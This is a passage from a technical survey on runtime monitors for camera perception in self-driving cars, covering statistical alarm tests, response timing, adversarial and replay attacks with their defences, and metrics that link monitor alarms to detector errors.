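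A guarantee for a whole drive is also much stricter than one for a random moment. Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on recorded Waymo traffic in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*. Their monitor estimated from overhead images whether a car had enough clearance ahead, and certified it as safe only when the estimate left a large enough margin for error. Two versions of the monitor each certified about 98% of the time steps as safe with 90% confidence at a random moment, but only 71% and 79% with 90% confidence over a whole 8.8-second scenario. The cars had enough clearance throughout, so withholding certification from the remaining time steps was unnecessary.

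### Adding up evidence over time

A faint fault may never produce a single extreme score, but many slightly unusual scores in a row are suspicious. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, combine p-values using a martingale, a running product that has no tendency to grow while the inputs are healthy. One form is

$$M_n=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon\,p_i^{\,\varepsilon-1},$$

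where $\varepsilon$ is now a setting between 0 and 1. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. Three p-values of 0.01 in a row multiply it by 125.

If healthy p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average factor is 1. The chance that the product ever reaches 1,000 is then at most 1 in 1,000, however long the monitor runs. But the product usually shrinks during healthy driving, which delays later alarms. After 1,000 healthy frames, it is typically so small that a fault that multiplies it by 5 each frame would take about 120 frames, or four seconds, to bring it back to 1.

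A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, avoids this by never falling below zero:

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+x_t-\delta).$$

Here $x_t$ is the evidence from the current frame and $\delta$ is an allowance for normal variation. The monitor raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Suppose healthy distance scores are about 0.02, with $\delta=0.04$ and $\tau=0.3$. A single score of 0.20 raises $S_t$ to 0.16, and it returns to zero over the next eight healthy frames. A faint fault with a steady score of 0.07 adds 0.03 per frame and triggers the alarm on the eleventh frame.

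Cai and Koutsoukos warn that a martingale computed on video keeps growing even when nothing is wrong, because successive frames are related. One of their methods therefore uses a neural network to generate 5 to 20 variations of the current frame, builds a martingale from those, and feeds its logarithm into a CUSUM. Another uses only the last 5 to 20 frames.

Both methods were tested on a simulated car approaching a stopped vehicle at 90 to 100 km/h while the rain increased. In 108 episodes with no more rain than in the training data, each setting raised at most two false alarms. In the other 92, both methods detected the heavier rain every time, with average delays of 12 to 21 frames at 20 frames per second. At its starting speed, the car would travel roughly 15 to 29 m in that time, which is 0.6 to 1 second. The settings were chosen by searching for short delays, apparently on the same episodes,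 so results on new drives could be worse. Generating 20 variations took 75 ms, longer than the 50 ms between frames, whereas the sliding-window method took about 2 ms.

Tests that keep a long history can become slow. *WATCH* (2025) compares newer martingale methods with one whose running time grows with the square of the number of observations. Such a method would quickly become impractical at 108,000 frames an hour.

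### Several time scales in one monitor

Different faults develop at different speeds, so one waiting time will not suit all of them. Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, propose running three monitors in parallel. One checks the present moment, one looks for patterns in the recent past, and one extrapolates trends into the near future. A controller combines their results with the AI model's output to produce a "safe output".

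For a camera, the first monitor could detect a blank frame immediately, and the second could detect a loose cable that corrupts one frame in ten. The third could detect that image contrast is falling and predict that it will reach its limit in four minutes, which leaves time to clean the lens.

Kaakai and Raffi have published results only for the present-time monitor, which checked brightness and blur in photographs of welds at a Renault factory. On 11,000 images, its recall was 0.90 to 1.00 for four kinds of degradation, but its precision was 0.68 to 0.79, so 21% to 32% of its alarms were false. The results don't show whether the other two monitors would reduce the share of false alarms.

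### Responding in time

How many false alarms a system can tolerate depends on what it does about them.

| Response | When it suits | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the frame | One corrupted image | 33 ms longer without a new image |
| Distrust one camera | A lasting fault, if other sensors cover the area | Less coverage or redundancy |
| Clean the lens | Dirt | Water, and a briefly blocked view |
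| Slow down | A reduced view of the road | Delay, and some risk from traffic behind |
| Hand over to a driver | A fault the system cannot work around | A driver who learns to ignore alarms |
| Stop | No safe way to continue | A stationary vehicle, possibly in traffic |

Even a mild response can cause problems if it happens often. *SoildNet* (2019), a detector for dirty lenses, prioritises recognising clean ones because false alarms cause the car to wash clean lenses and empty its water tank. Discarding frames also needs a limit, since a vehicle that discards every frame from a camera for a second is driving without that camera during that time.

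The response has to fit into the time that detection leaves. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s and its only forward camera fails just as an obstacle comes into view 100 m ahead. Braking at 6 m/s², the car needs

$$\frac{30^2}{2\times6}=75\text{ m}$$

to stop. The remaining 25 m give it 0.83 seconds. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the monitor has about 0.6 seconds, or 18 frames, to raise the alarm. In the earlier example with low sun, an 18-frame rule would still cause nearly two false alarms an hour, far too many for emergency stops.

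The car could escalate its response in stages. After three flagged frames it could switch from the camera to lidar or radar, then slow down if the flags continue, and stop only if the fault persists and no other sensor covers the road. Slowing down early leaves more time for the later stages. At 20 m/s, the car needs 33 m to brake to a stop, so an obstacle 100 m away leaves more than three seconds for detection and brake response. Handing control to a driver takes much longer. If the driver needs five seconds to regain control at 30 m/s, the car travels 150 m in that time.

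Monitoring papers often name such responses without testing them. Cai and Koutsoukos suggest switching to another controller or to human supervision, and *LSRE* leaves slowing, replanning and handover to future work. *Dual Stress* (2026), which describes a monitor for robot navigation, tested braking by rerunning 85 simulated collisions in which the alarm had sounded. Full braking from the moment of the alarm prevented 82 of them, so the alarms usually left enough time to stop. The paper has not yet compared this with braking at moments when there was no alarm, which might have prevented many of the same collisions.

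## What deliberate interference can hide

An attacker can choose a change to the camera input that stays below the monitor's threshold, whereas mud lands on a lens at random. Recall measured on accidental faults is therefore a poor guide to how often a monitor would catch deliberate ones.

Attackers can change the scene, for example by adding a printed pattern that a detector misreads, or use a projector or flickering lamp to alter the light that reaches the lens. They can also disturb the camera's hardware with sound or electromagnetic interference. An attacker with access to the data stream can edit images before they reach the neural network or replace them with old ones. An adversarial input is one designed to make a network fail.

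### How little has to change

A histogram limits what a monitor can detect when only a small part of the image changes. Each altered pixel leaves at most one bin and enters one other. If a fraction $f$ of the pixels changes, the normalised histograms before and after, $h$ and $k$, satisfy

$$\tfrac12\sum_i\lvert h_i-k_i\rvert\le f.$$

Changing 1% of the pixels therefore moves at most 1% of the histogram's mass, and the histogram intersection stays at 0.99 or higher. Correlation has a similar limit:

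$$r\ge\sqrt{1-\frac{2f^2}{\sum_i(h_i-\bar h)^2}},$$

as long as the expression under the root is positive. For the earlier reference histogram of (10%, 40%, 30%, 20%), the sum is 0.05, so no change to 1% of the pixels can lower the correlation below 0.998.

A pedestrian can occupy much less than 1% of an image. In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, someone 1.7 m tall and 0.5 m wide standing 20 m away covers about 85 × 25 pixels, or 0.23% of a 1280 × 720 frame. Dividing the frame into 20 cells helps only a little, because the pedestrian still fills less than 5% of one cell.

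*Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (Hasan, Salek and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of change on video from a road junction in South Carolina. The attack erased road users and filled the gaps with plausible background. The edited frames scored above 0.996 on a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, but detections fell by up to 98%. Several ready-made tamper-detection networks had limited success telling the edited frames from real ones.

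Raw-pixel cosine distance has a different weakness, because it hardly responds to small changes even when they affect every pixel. If the root-mean-square change is $e$ and the root-mean-square pixel value of the original is $q$, the distance is at most

$$1-\sqrt{1-\frac{e^2}{q^2}}.$$

The table applies this to the photograph from the earlier example, which had a mean brightness of 110 and a standard deviation of 50, so $q$ is about 121. The last column gives results from published tests on other images.

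| Change | Largest possible cosine distance | Effect in the published test |
|---|---|---|
| Road users erased (root-mean-square change up to 2.6 levels) | 0.0002 | Detections down by up to 98% |
| Every pixel within 4 levels of its original value | 0.0005 | Driving score down from 100 to 23 |
| Every pixel within 16 levels | 0.009 | Detector's average precision down from 30.2 to 0.18 |

By comparison, the same photograph has a cosine distance of about 0.09 from a blank frame, and shifting a row of narrow stripes by one pixel gave a distance of 0.10. A threshold low enough to catch these attacks would flag almost every frame from a moving camera.

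The driving score comes from *AD²*, by Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), who attacked two simulated self-driving systems on a single route. The same small changes lowered the other system's score only from 74 to 70. The 16-level result comes from *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, by Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), who altered 1,000 driving images to mislead particular networks.

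Their results also give a reason to keep a monitor's encoder separate from the detector. Images altered to mislead one detector reduced the average precision of another network with the same backbone from 19.8 to 1.5. A detector with a different type of backbone fell only from 31.8 to 17.0.

### Testing whether the network's answer is stable

Since the pixels reveal so little, several methods check the network's output instead. *VisionGuard* (Kantaros, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020), an early example, relies on the observation that slight compression often changes a classifier's output for an adversarial image but seldom for an ordinary one.

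VisionGuard runs the classifier on the original image and on a copy after JPEG compression. It then compares the two sets of softmax outputs, $p$ and $q$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The result depends on the order of the two outputs, so VisionGuard computes it both ways and uses the smaller value. If compression changes the outputs for two classes from (0.90, 0.10) to (0.85, 0.15), the score is about 0.01. A change to (0.20, 0.80) gives 1.15, which is much more likely to exceed the threshold.

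On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the AUROC ranged from 0.86 to more than 0.99, depending on the attack. On small images of handwritten digits, it was as low as 0.57. Each ImageNet check took 0.08 seconds, which is most of the 0.1 seconds between frames at ten frames per second.

VisionGuard could not distinguish clean images from images with mild random noise. Kantaros and colleagues treat this as an advantage, because dust on the lens should not cause false alarms. But VisionGuard therefore can't replace a check for accidental faults. They tested only small digital changes to classifier inputs and left physical attacks to future work.

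*AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019) applies a similar test to video. It uses optical flow to warp earlier frames into predictions of the current one, then runs the network on both the predictions and the real frame. An adversarial change designed for one frame usually loses its effect in the warped images, so the network's outputs differ. The paper reports detecting over 95% of adversarial frames, with detection taking about 0.03 to 0.4 seconds.

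Stronger attacks on object detectors were harder for AdvIT to catch. With one earlier frame, Xiao and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.98 for changes of up to 2 levels and 0.84 for changes of up to 32. Using five earlier frames raised the AUROC for the larger changes to 0.95. AdvIT still worked when the earlier frames were also adversarial, provided that the attack had altered each one independently. A printed pattern is harder to detect because it moves with the scene. Warping would carry it into the predicted frame, where it could mislead the network in the same way.

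Chen, Monteuuis and Petit compare the outputs of two networks on the same image, one that draws boxes around objects and one that traces their outlines. For each network, they compute the share of its objects that the other also found in the same place with the same label, and take the harmonic mean of the two shares. If the networks find ten and eight objects and agree on six, the shares are 0.60 and 0.75 and the score is 0.67. A low score triggers an alarm. The best pairs had an AUROC of 0.999, and all 30 pairs exceeded 0.85, but each attack tested targeted only one of the two networks.

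### Attackers who know the defence

A realistic attacker may know how the monitor works and design an attack to get past it. *Detection Defenses* (2023) argues that only tests with such attackers can show that a defence works. It designs such attacks for optical flow, which AdvIT depends on. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compares 11 defences and finds that attackers who adapt to them can bypass many.

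Kantaros and colleagues concede that an informed attacker may bypass VisionGuard, though choosing the compression at random makes this harder. Xiao and colleagues report that AdvIT's detection rate hardly changed when they attacked it with full knowledge of the method. This result is encouraging, but a team testing its own defence may miss an attack that an opponent would find.

In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) tested existing defences on drones that follow a person. They used an umbrella printed with a pattern that makes the drone misjudge its distance. One defence, PercepGuard, checks whether a tracked object moves as objects of its class normally do. It raised an alarm in 60.7% of cases for an ordinary version of the pattern, but in only 2.8% for one designed to evade it.

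Alarms from a second defence, VOGUES, fell from 88.8% to 52.4%. A harmless umbrella triggered VOGUES even more often, 66.3% of the time. An operator who loosened VOGUES enough to accept umbrellas would probably accept most of the attacks too.

Attackers can also exploit persistence rules. Sahu and colleagues blurred only one frame in every 11, about twice a second, and one system's driving score still fell from 100 to 36. A rule that requires three flagged frames in a row would never raise an alarm, even if the monitor recognised every blurred frame. Longer attacks can get errors past rules that accept a detection once several frames agree. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026), printed patches caused errors that lasted six to eight frames on average, long enough to satisfy a rule that requires three to five frames to agree.

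### Old video that looks current

Unlike a frozen frame, a replayed recording shows a scene that moves naturally. Its images are sharp and have realistic noise, and each closely resembles the one before. A monitor that compares successive frames can detect the jump from live video to the recording, but after that it compares recorded frames only with each other. If the monitor accepts the first few recorded frames, it will also add them to its clean reference.

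*A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) analyses the same problem in control systems and shows that a detector based on prediction errors may raise an alarm only when the replay starts, or not at all if the recording closely matches the current measurements. On a straight, empty motorway, video recorded ten seconds earlier could match the live view well.

Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, gave genuine sensor data false timestamps, so that the perception system combined camera and lidar data from different moments. Delaying the camera images by three frames reduced the accuracy of one object tracker by 73%. A detector that relied mainly on lidar was barely affected by late camera images, but lost 88.5% of its average precision for cars when the lidar data was one frame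 late.

Shahriar and colleagues trained a monitor to recognise how closely camera and lidar embeddings normally match over three successive messages. Its AUROC was 0.97 and 0.99 on two datasets when the delay was constant, but 0.92 and 0.88 when it varied at random. Such a check has less evidence of a delay if both sensors are late by the same amount, because their data still agrees. Delaying both by five frames reduced tracking accuracy by only 1.4%, though at ten frames per second the data was half a second old.

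### Proving where a frame came from, and when

The CRCs described earlier detect accidental damage, but an attacker who changes an image can calculate a new CRC. A message authentication code prevents this because computing it requires a secret key. The camera sends a code with each frame, and the receiver checks it with the same key. Without the key, an attacker has practically no chance of producing a valid code for an altered image, however small the alteration.

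Camera links are beginning to support this. Version 1.0 of MIPI's CSE provided error checks, and version 2.0 adds tamper protection and optional encryption. A companion specification lets the system verify the identity of its components. Another MIPI specification protects the channel that carries commands to the camera, because a false command could stop the stream or change the exposure.

Authentication alone doesn't stop a replay, because an old frame still has a valid code. The camera must also include a counter or timestamp in the data that the code protects. A counter exposes a repeated frame, but not a stream in which every frame arrives late and in order. A timestamp can expose the delay if the camera's and receiver's clocks are both reliable. Shahriar and colleagues note that the usual protocol for synchronising clocks in cars has no built-in authentication, so they recommend combining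 several time sources.

Peri and Wool propose a freshness test that needs no secret key. The receiver instructs the camera to change the width of each frame by a small, random number of pixels, then checks that the frame has the requested width. A recording will usually have the wrong width. If there were 16 equally likely widths, an attacker would guess three in a row correctly about once in 4,096 attempts. The wrong width also distorts a fake sign pasted into the stream, which makes the sign harder for the detector to recognise.

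In the tests, the most successful attack displayed a fake stop sign for 0.2 seconds and had a 0.2% chance of success, while the car would have needed about 2.5 seconds to stop. This assumes that the attacker cannot read the width requests or edit the current frame in time to pass it on.

Authentication protects a frame only between the camera and the point where the receiver checks its authentication code. Hasan and colleagues consider an attacker with access to the roadside computer that processes the video. If the attacker edits a frame after that computer has checked the code, the check won't detect the change. Authentication also can't help when the camera accurately records a misleading pattern on a real object.

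### Motion data and a second viewpoint

Motion sensors can expose replayed video that looks convincing by itself. If a car is turning at 20 degrees per second but the video shows it driving straight, the images cannot be current. The check is weaker on a straight road at constant speed, and useless for a fixed roadside camera. It also requires motion data that the attacker does not control. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes attacks on motion sensors, including one that uses electromagnetic signals to corrupt the data between a sensor and a drone's flight controller.

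A second camera can reveal an edited or replayed stream if the attacker has changed only one of them. It may also reveal light projected into one lens, because the false image doesn't shift between the two views as a real object would. But both cameras can photograph the same printed pattern, so comparing their views may not reveal it. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) found that such patterns can mislead both traditional stereo matching and networks that estimate distance from two cameras. Lidar is a better cross-check here because it doesn't rely on the printed pattern to measure distance.

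A disagreement between sensors helps only if the car takes it into account. Peri and Wool note that, for safety, many driving systems respond to a confident detection from any one sensor. In such a system, a fake stop sign in one camera's image could stop the car even if every other sensor showed an empty roadside.

### Where simple checks still help

Simple checks work best against interference that visibly damages the image. Sahu and colleagues tested a basic measure of sharpness on three simulated attacks. It detected every frame blurred by sound waves that disturb the camera's stabiliser, but only 12% of frames with coloured stripes from electromagnetic interference and none with small digital changes. It also wrongly flagged about 10% of healthy frames.

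Their own detector, AD², is a small neural network that compares three overlapping cameras across two successive frames. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly. Training and testing both took place in simulation, on different routes but with the same three kinds of attack, and the attackers did not know about the detector. The result therefore doesn't show how AD² would handle a new attack.

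| Interference | What simple image checks may reveal | Other protection |
|---|---|---|
| Covered lens, dazzling light or strong blur | Loss of detail, or a large change in brightness | A different type of sensor |
| Flickering light | Brightness changes, if they are larger than normal | A separate light sensor |
| Whole fake frame | A jump between frames, or disagreement with another camera | Authentication |
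| Small edit, or tiny changes to every pixel | Usually nothing | Authentication up to the network's input |
| Replayed video | Perhaps a jump at the start, or disagreement with another camera | Authenticated counters and timestamps, motion data |
| Printed pattern in the scene | Usually nothing | Lidar or radar, and a more robust detector |

*Over the Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks Against Video Recognition Networks* (2021) used flickering light to mislead action-recognition networks for video, adding the same brightness offset to every pixel in a frame and varying it over time. A uniform offset doesn't change pixel correlation unless it pushes pixels to the ends of the brightness scale. A brightness check can detect the offset, unless engineers have made the check lenient enough to accept passing shadows and tunnel lights.

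Even when an alarm is correct, the system cannot tell from it whether the cause is an attack or an accident, and an automatic response can help an attacker. Peri and Wool consider an attacker who wants to stop the car safely to steal it or its cargo. If the car stops whenever its camera fails a check, that attacker can use a crudely corrupted image instead of a convincing stop sign.

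## Whether an input alarm predicts a perception error

An alarm from an image comparison means only that the image differs from what the monitor expected, whether the cause is an attack or mud. The danger comes from perception errors, and a changed image does not always cause one. The table gives an example of each combination of changed or unchanged image and correct or wrong output, where "changed" means altered by a fault or by interference.

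| | Perception right | Perception wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Image changed | A few dead pixels that the detector tolerates | A leaf on the lens that hides a pedestrian |
| Image unchanged | Ordinary driving | An overturned truck that the detector misses in clear light |

An input monitor should flag both images in the top row. The alarm about the leaf is useful, but the one about the dead pixels may lead the vehicle to discard an image it could have used. The monitor should pass both images in the bottom row, including the one in which the perception system missed a truck.

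Image-level recall, the share of changed images that a monitor flags, ignores detector errors on unchanged images and doesn't distinguish changes that cause errors from changes that don't. Suppose a fault changes 100 of 1,000 images, and the detector makes an error on 40 of those and on 60 of the other 900. A monitor that flags 90 of the changed images and nothing else has an image-level recall of 0.90 and no false alarms. But it catches only 30 to 40 of the detector's 100 errors, and 50 to 60 of its 90 alarms are on images that the detector handled correctly.

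The same caution applies to the camera-tamper results, because Ma and colleagues counted altered images and ran no perception system on them.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that take the perception system's errors into account. In their simplest form, every error is equally dangerous, and the measures are shares of all $n$ images:

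$$SG=\frac{\text{wrong and rejected}}{n},\qquad RH=\frac{\text{wrong and accepted}}{n},\qquad AC=\frac{\text{right and rejected}}{n}.$$

Safety gain (SG) is the share of images on which perception was wrong and the monitor raised an alarm. Residual hazard (RH) is the share on which perception was wrong and the monitor raised no alarm. Availability cost (AC) is the share of images that the monitor rejected although perception was right. In the example above, the safety gain is 0.03 to 0.04, the residual hazard 0.06 to 0.07 and the availability cost 0.05 to 0.06.

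Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the perception system's error rate. The monitor's recall for perception errors is the safety gain divided by this error rate, and its false-positive rate is the availability cost divided by the share of images that perception got right.

A high safety gain alone is weak evidence that a monitor is useful, because a monitor that rejects every image leaves no residual hazard. Even one that rejects a random fifth of the images catches about a fifth of the errors. A useful monitor must reject a larger share of the wrong outputs than of the right ones.

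Guerin and colleagues trained a classifier on small photographs in ten categories, then tested two monitors on ordinary photographs and on copies with altered brightness. One monitor used the classifier's internal features, and the other used features from an auto-encoder, a separate network that learns to reproduce images.

The auto-encoder monitor had a safety gain of 0.184, a residual hazard of 0.140 and an availability cost of 0.304. It therefore rejected 57% of the images that the classifier got wrong and 45% of those it got right. The other monitor had values of 0.074, 0.251 and 0.154, so it rejected 23% of each group, which is no better than chance. Guerin and colleagues also scored the monitors on how well they recognised the altered images. The auto-encoder monitor was much better at this, but it had a smaller advantage in finding the classifier's errors.

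The general form of the measures replaces the counts with scores for what happens after each output. Let $S$ be the average future safety score and $M$ the average progress with the task. A subscript $m$ means with the monitor, 0 means without it, and an asterisk means with perfect perception:

$$SG=S_m-S_0,\qquad RH=S_*-S_m,\qquad AC=M_0-M_m.$$

Engineers can then give a missed pedestrian on the road more weight than one on the pavement. They can also count harm that the monitor itself causes, so the safety gain can be negative.

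### From a wrong output to an accident

Guerin and colleagues applied both forms to a simulated car with an emergency brake. In each run, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. The monitor stopped the car if the image's contrast fell below a threshold, or if the detector's boxes changed implausibly between frames, such as when a box suddenly appeared in front of the car. The test had 53 runs of 220 frames each and included 12 kinds of image damage, among them smoke, sun flare, rain and noise.

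| Scoring | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors, frame by frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor did well on single frames, catching about three-quarters of those with detector errors and rejecting about 9% of the others. But it prevented only about half of the eight or so collisions that happened without it, and it cut the car's driving time by 80%.

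The availability costs differ so much because an alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. A false alarm in the first second therefore lost nearly the whole drive, but counted as only one frame in the other score. The simulated car also stopped instantly, so a real car with the same monitor would probably avoid fewer collisions.

The rule about sudden boxes was meant to catch false detections, but a real pedestrian who steps out suddenly can also trigger it. Stopping is then the right response, even though the detector has made no error. A frame-by-frame score counts this as a false alarm, although the accident score may credit it with preventing an accident.

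False alarms can also create danger. In another test by Guerin and colleagues, a drone had to choose an emergency landing place from aerial images, and a monitor checked each candidate at higher resolution. If the monitor rejects a good place and finds no other, the drone stops its motors and parachutes down wherever it is. The monitor removed 80% of the hazard when the researchers scored each candidate separately, but only about a third when they scored the place where the drone would have landed.

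Some perception errors have no consequences, because the rest of the system compensates. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, by He, Schumann and Yu, describes a simulated aircraft that taxis along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images, and a controller steers by those estimates. The controller can correct for brief errors, so the monitor's rules ignore them. One rule raises an alarm only if a heading error of more than 10 degrees lasts for about ten seconds. Ten seconds would be far too long for a car on a road, which has much less room to drift.

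### What camera faults do to detectors

An alarm about a fault is more useful if that fault usually leads to errors, but some visible damage hardly affects a detector. Ceccarelli and Secci tested this by simulating their catalogue of camera failures in 130 settings. They applied each setting to about 500 images from the KITTI driving dataset and ran six object detectors, all old by current standards. Four detectors used a single camera. The other two used a stereo pair, and for these they damaged only one image in each pair.

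The table gives the average precision for finding cars, in percent. Where a fault had several settings, the ranges cover the detectors' averages across those settings unless otherwise noted in the row.

| Fault | Four single-camera detectors | Two stereo detectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86–89 | 90 |
| Dirt on the lens | 84–88 | 90 |
| Scratched or broken lens | 82–87 | 89 |
| Raindrops | 67–74 | 84–87 |
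| Raindrops, worst setting | 21–41 | 71–81 |
| Mild colour fringes, no blur | 23–56 | 58–80 |
| Strong colour fringes with blur | 1–14 | 29–38 |
| Colour removed | Below 10 | About 87 for one; the other failed to run |

Most of the dirt and scratches had little effect, as did 500 scattered dead pixels, which lowered no detector's score by more than about four points. Colour fringes, which appear when the camera fails to correct for the lens bending each colour differently, were far more damaging.

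Removing the colour degraded the single-camera detectors even more, but a monitor that compares greyscale histograms would not detect it. Ceccarelli and Secci used the standard weights for converting colour to grey, so a histogram computed with those weights would be the same before and after. A histogram of hue and saturation would change drastically.

Average precision can hide dangerous errors because it covers a whole set of images, so dirt that hides one nearby car may barely change it. These figures also leave out pedestrians. The small drop in average precision that the table shows for dirt is therefore weak evidence that a vehicle can ignore dirt. The detectors were also more fragile when locating cars in three dimensions than in the flat image. With mild colour fringes, one stereo detector's average precision in three dimensions fell from 71% to 1%, while in the flat image it was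 still 58%.

Ceccarelli and Secci also tested 17 of the faults on a camera-only program driving a simulated car. They ran 2,700 drives, including those with clean images, which took about 80 hours. The program collided four times in 150 drives with clean images and five times with one dead pixel. Black images, blur, noise, condensation and a broken lens caused the worst results.

Even so, some drives with a completely black image succeeded because the road was straight and clear. A score based only on collisions would count an alarm in those drives as unnecessary, although the car had no usable camera image. Accident counts are therefore of little use for evaluating a monitor without many varied drives.

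Those faults were all digital. Wan, Keen and colleagues (2025) changed the lens itself and ran a current type of detector. Their work was part of *VALISENS*, a German project that combines sensors on cars and at the roadside.

| Lens | Images | Mean average precision | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 60 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Broken | 50 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Partly covered by a leaf | 51 | 0.28 | 0.34 |

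The detector lost about a sixth of its precision with the broken lens and more than half with the leaf. With so few images, differences between the scenes may explain part of these drops, especially the one with the broken lens. The detector was also far from perfect with a clear lens, and no lens monitor can catch those errors.

Wan and colleagues also trained networks to recognise camera faults such as dirt, ice and permanent sensor defects. The version they chose was right about 96.7% of the time and took 10 milliseconds per image. They tested it separately, on recorded images, so the result does not show how often a fault alarm coincides with a detection error. They had also planned to cover gradual ageing, but repeated heating and cooling of the cameras caused no significant loss of sharpness, so they concentrated on faults that can affect images immediately.

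### A runway detector and its monitors

Dario and colleagues measured alarms and errors on the same images. They trained a small detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway, reported a false one, or drew a box that overlapped too little with the true one. The detector made errors on 20.2% of the ordinary test images.

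They tested three monitors, separately and in sequence. One checks the aircraft's position and attitude, another checks the four image statistics described earlier, and the third checks for unusual patterns in the network's raw scores. The final column, calculated from their results, gives the error rate among the images the monitor did not reject.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
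|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Position and attitude | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
| Image statistics | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
| Raw scores | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught about half of the errors but also rejected 39% of the images that the detector had handled correctly, so the detector was only slightly more reliable on the remaining images than on the full set.

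The image statistics contributed almost nothing on these images. If that monitor had rejected the same number of images at random, its expected safety gain would have been 0.039 and its availability cost 0.152, almost the same as the measured values. The raw scores gave a similar safety gain with less than half the availability cost.

The image statistics should work better on corrupted images. Dario and colleagues applied five kinds of corruption to every test image at three strengths, which gave 15 more test sets. The table covers the ordinary images and nine of these sets. The last two columns, again calculated from the published values, show the share of the detector's errors and the share of its correct outputs that the monitor rejected.

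| Images | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors rejected | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% |
| Slightly too bright | 0.238 | 0.043 | 0.572 | 85% | 80% |
| Far too bright | 0.605 | 0.000 | 0.395 | 100% | 100% |
| Slightly out of focus | 0.073 | 0.173 | 0.267 | 30% | 35% |
| Moderately out of focus | 0.421 | 0.000 | 0.579 | 100% | 100% |
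| Light fog | 0.089 | 0.153 | 0.311 | 37% | 41% |
| Heavy fog | 0.281 | 0.012 | 0.666 | 96% | 94% |
| Medium frosted blur | 0.060 | 0.327 | 0.134 | 16% | 22% |
| Heavy frosted blur | 0.284 | 0.124 | 0.433 | 70% | 73% |
| Heavy noise | 0.816 | 0.000 | 0.184 | 100% | 100% |

A monitor can reach a residual hazard of 0.000 by rejecting every image. This happened with the images that were far too bright, for which the other two numbers, 0.605 and 0.395, add up to 1. Six of the 15 corrupted sets had no residual hazard. The monitor rejected every image in five of them and 99.8% of the images in the sixth, which had the lightest noise.

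The last two columns are nearly equal in almost every row, and the monitor sometimes rejected correct outputs more often than errors. It was good at detecting strong corruption, but within each set its alarms barely predicted which images the detector would get wrong. Across all 15 corrupted sets, it rejected 82% of the errors and 71% of the correct outputs, mainly because stronger corruption caused both more alarms and more errors.

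Dario and colleagues consider high rejection rates acceptable for severely corrupted images, because these are rare in practice. That is reasonable for heavy noise, where the detector was usually wrong, but less convincing for heavy fog, where the detector was still right on 71% of the images and the monitor rejected nearly all of them. They also conclude that the monitors currently reject too many usable images to be used in safety-critical systems.

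The monitor based on raw scores had the opposite weakness. On ordinary images, it rejected 20% of the errors and 8% of the correct outputs, so an alarm was some evidence of an error. On images with heavy noise, it rejected 6% of the errors and 46% of the correct outputs, so an alarm was a sign that the detector was probably right. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend first removing badly corrupted images with an image check, then using the network's own signals on the rest.

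This test did not include histogram correlation or cosine distance. As input checks, both also lack information about the detector, so they probably have a similar limit unless a test on the detector in use shows otherwise. Moving the threshold would change how many images such a check rejects, but it can't add that information.

### A health index for driver-assistance cameras

Another approach is to weight each kind of image damage by how dangerous it is likely to be. In *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, Aher (2026) trained a neural network for advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS) to estimate the severity of 12 kinds of damage from a single image. The network needs no reference image, so it isn't an input-consistency monitor, but Aher tested whether its alarms come before the detector fails.

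The network's estimates feed into a health index between 0 and 1:

$$H=\prod_{i=1}^{12}(1-s_i)^{w_i}.$$

Here $s_i$ is the severity of each kind of damage, from 0 to 1, and $w_i$ is its weight. A covered lens has the highest weight, 1.84, and JPEG compression the lowest, 0.76. A covered lens with a severity of 0.3 lowers the index to $0.7^{1.84}\approx0.52$, which Aher classes as critical. Compression of the same severity lowers it only to $0.7^{0.76}\approx0.76$, in the "degraded" range. Because the factors multiply, one severe fault is enough to bring the index close to zero. Aher chose the weights by judgement and advises recalibrating the alarm thresholds for each vehicle.

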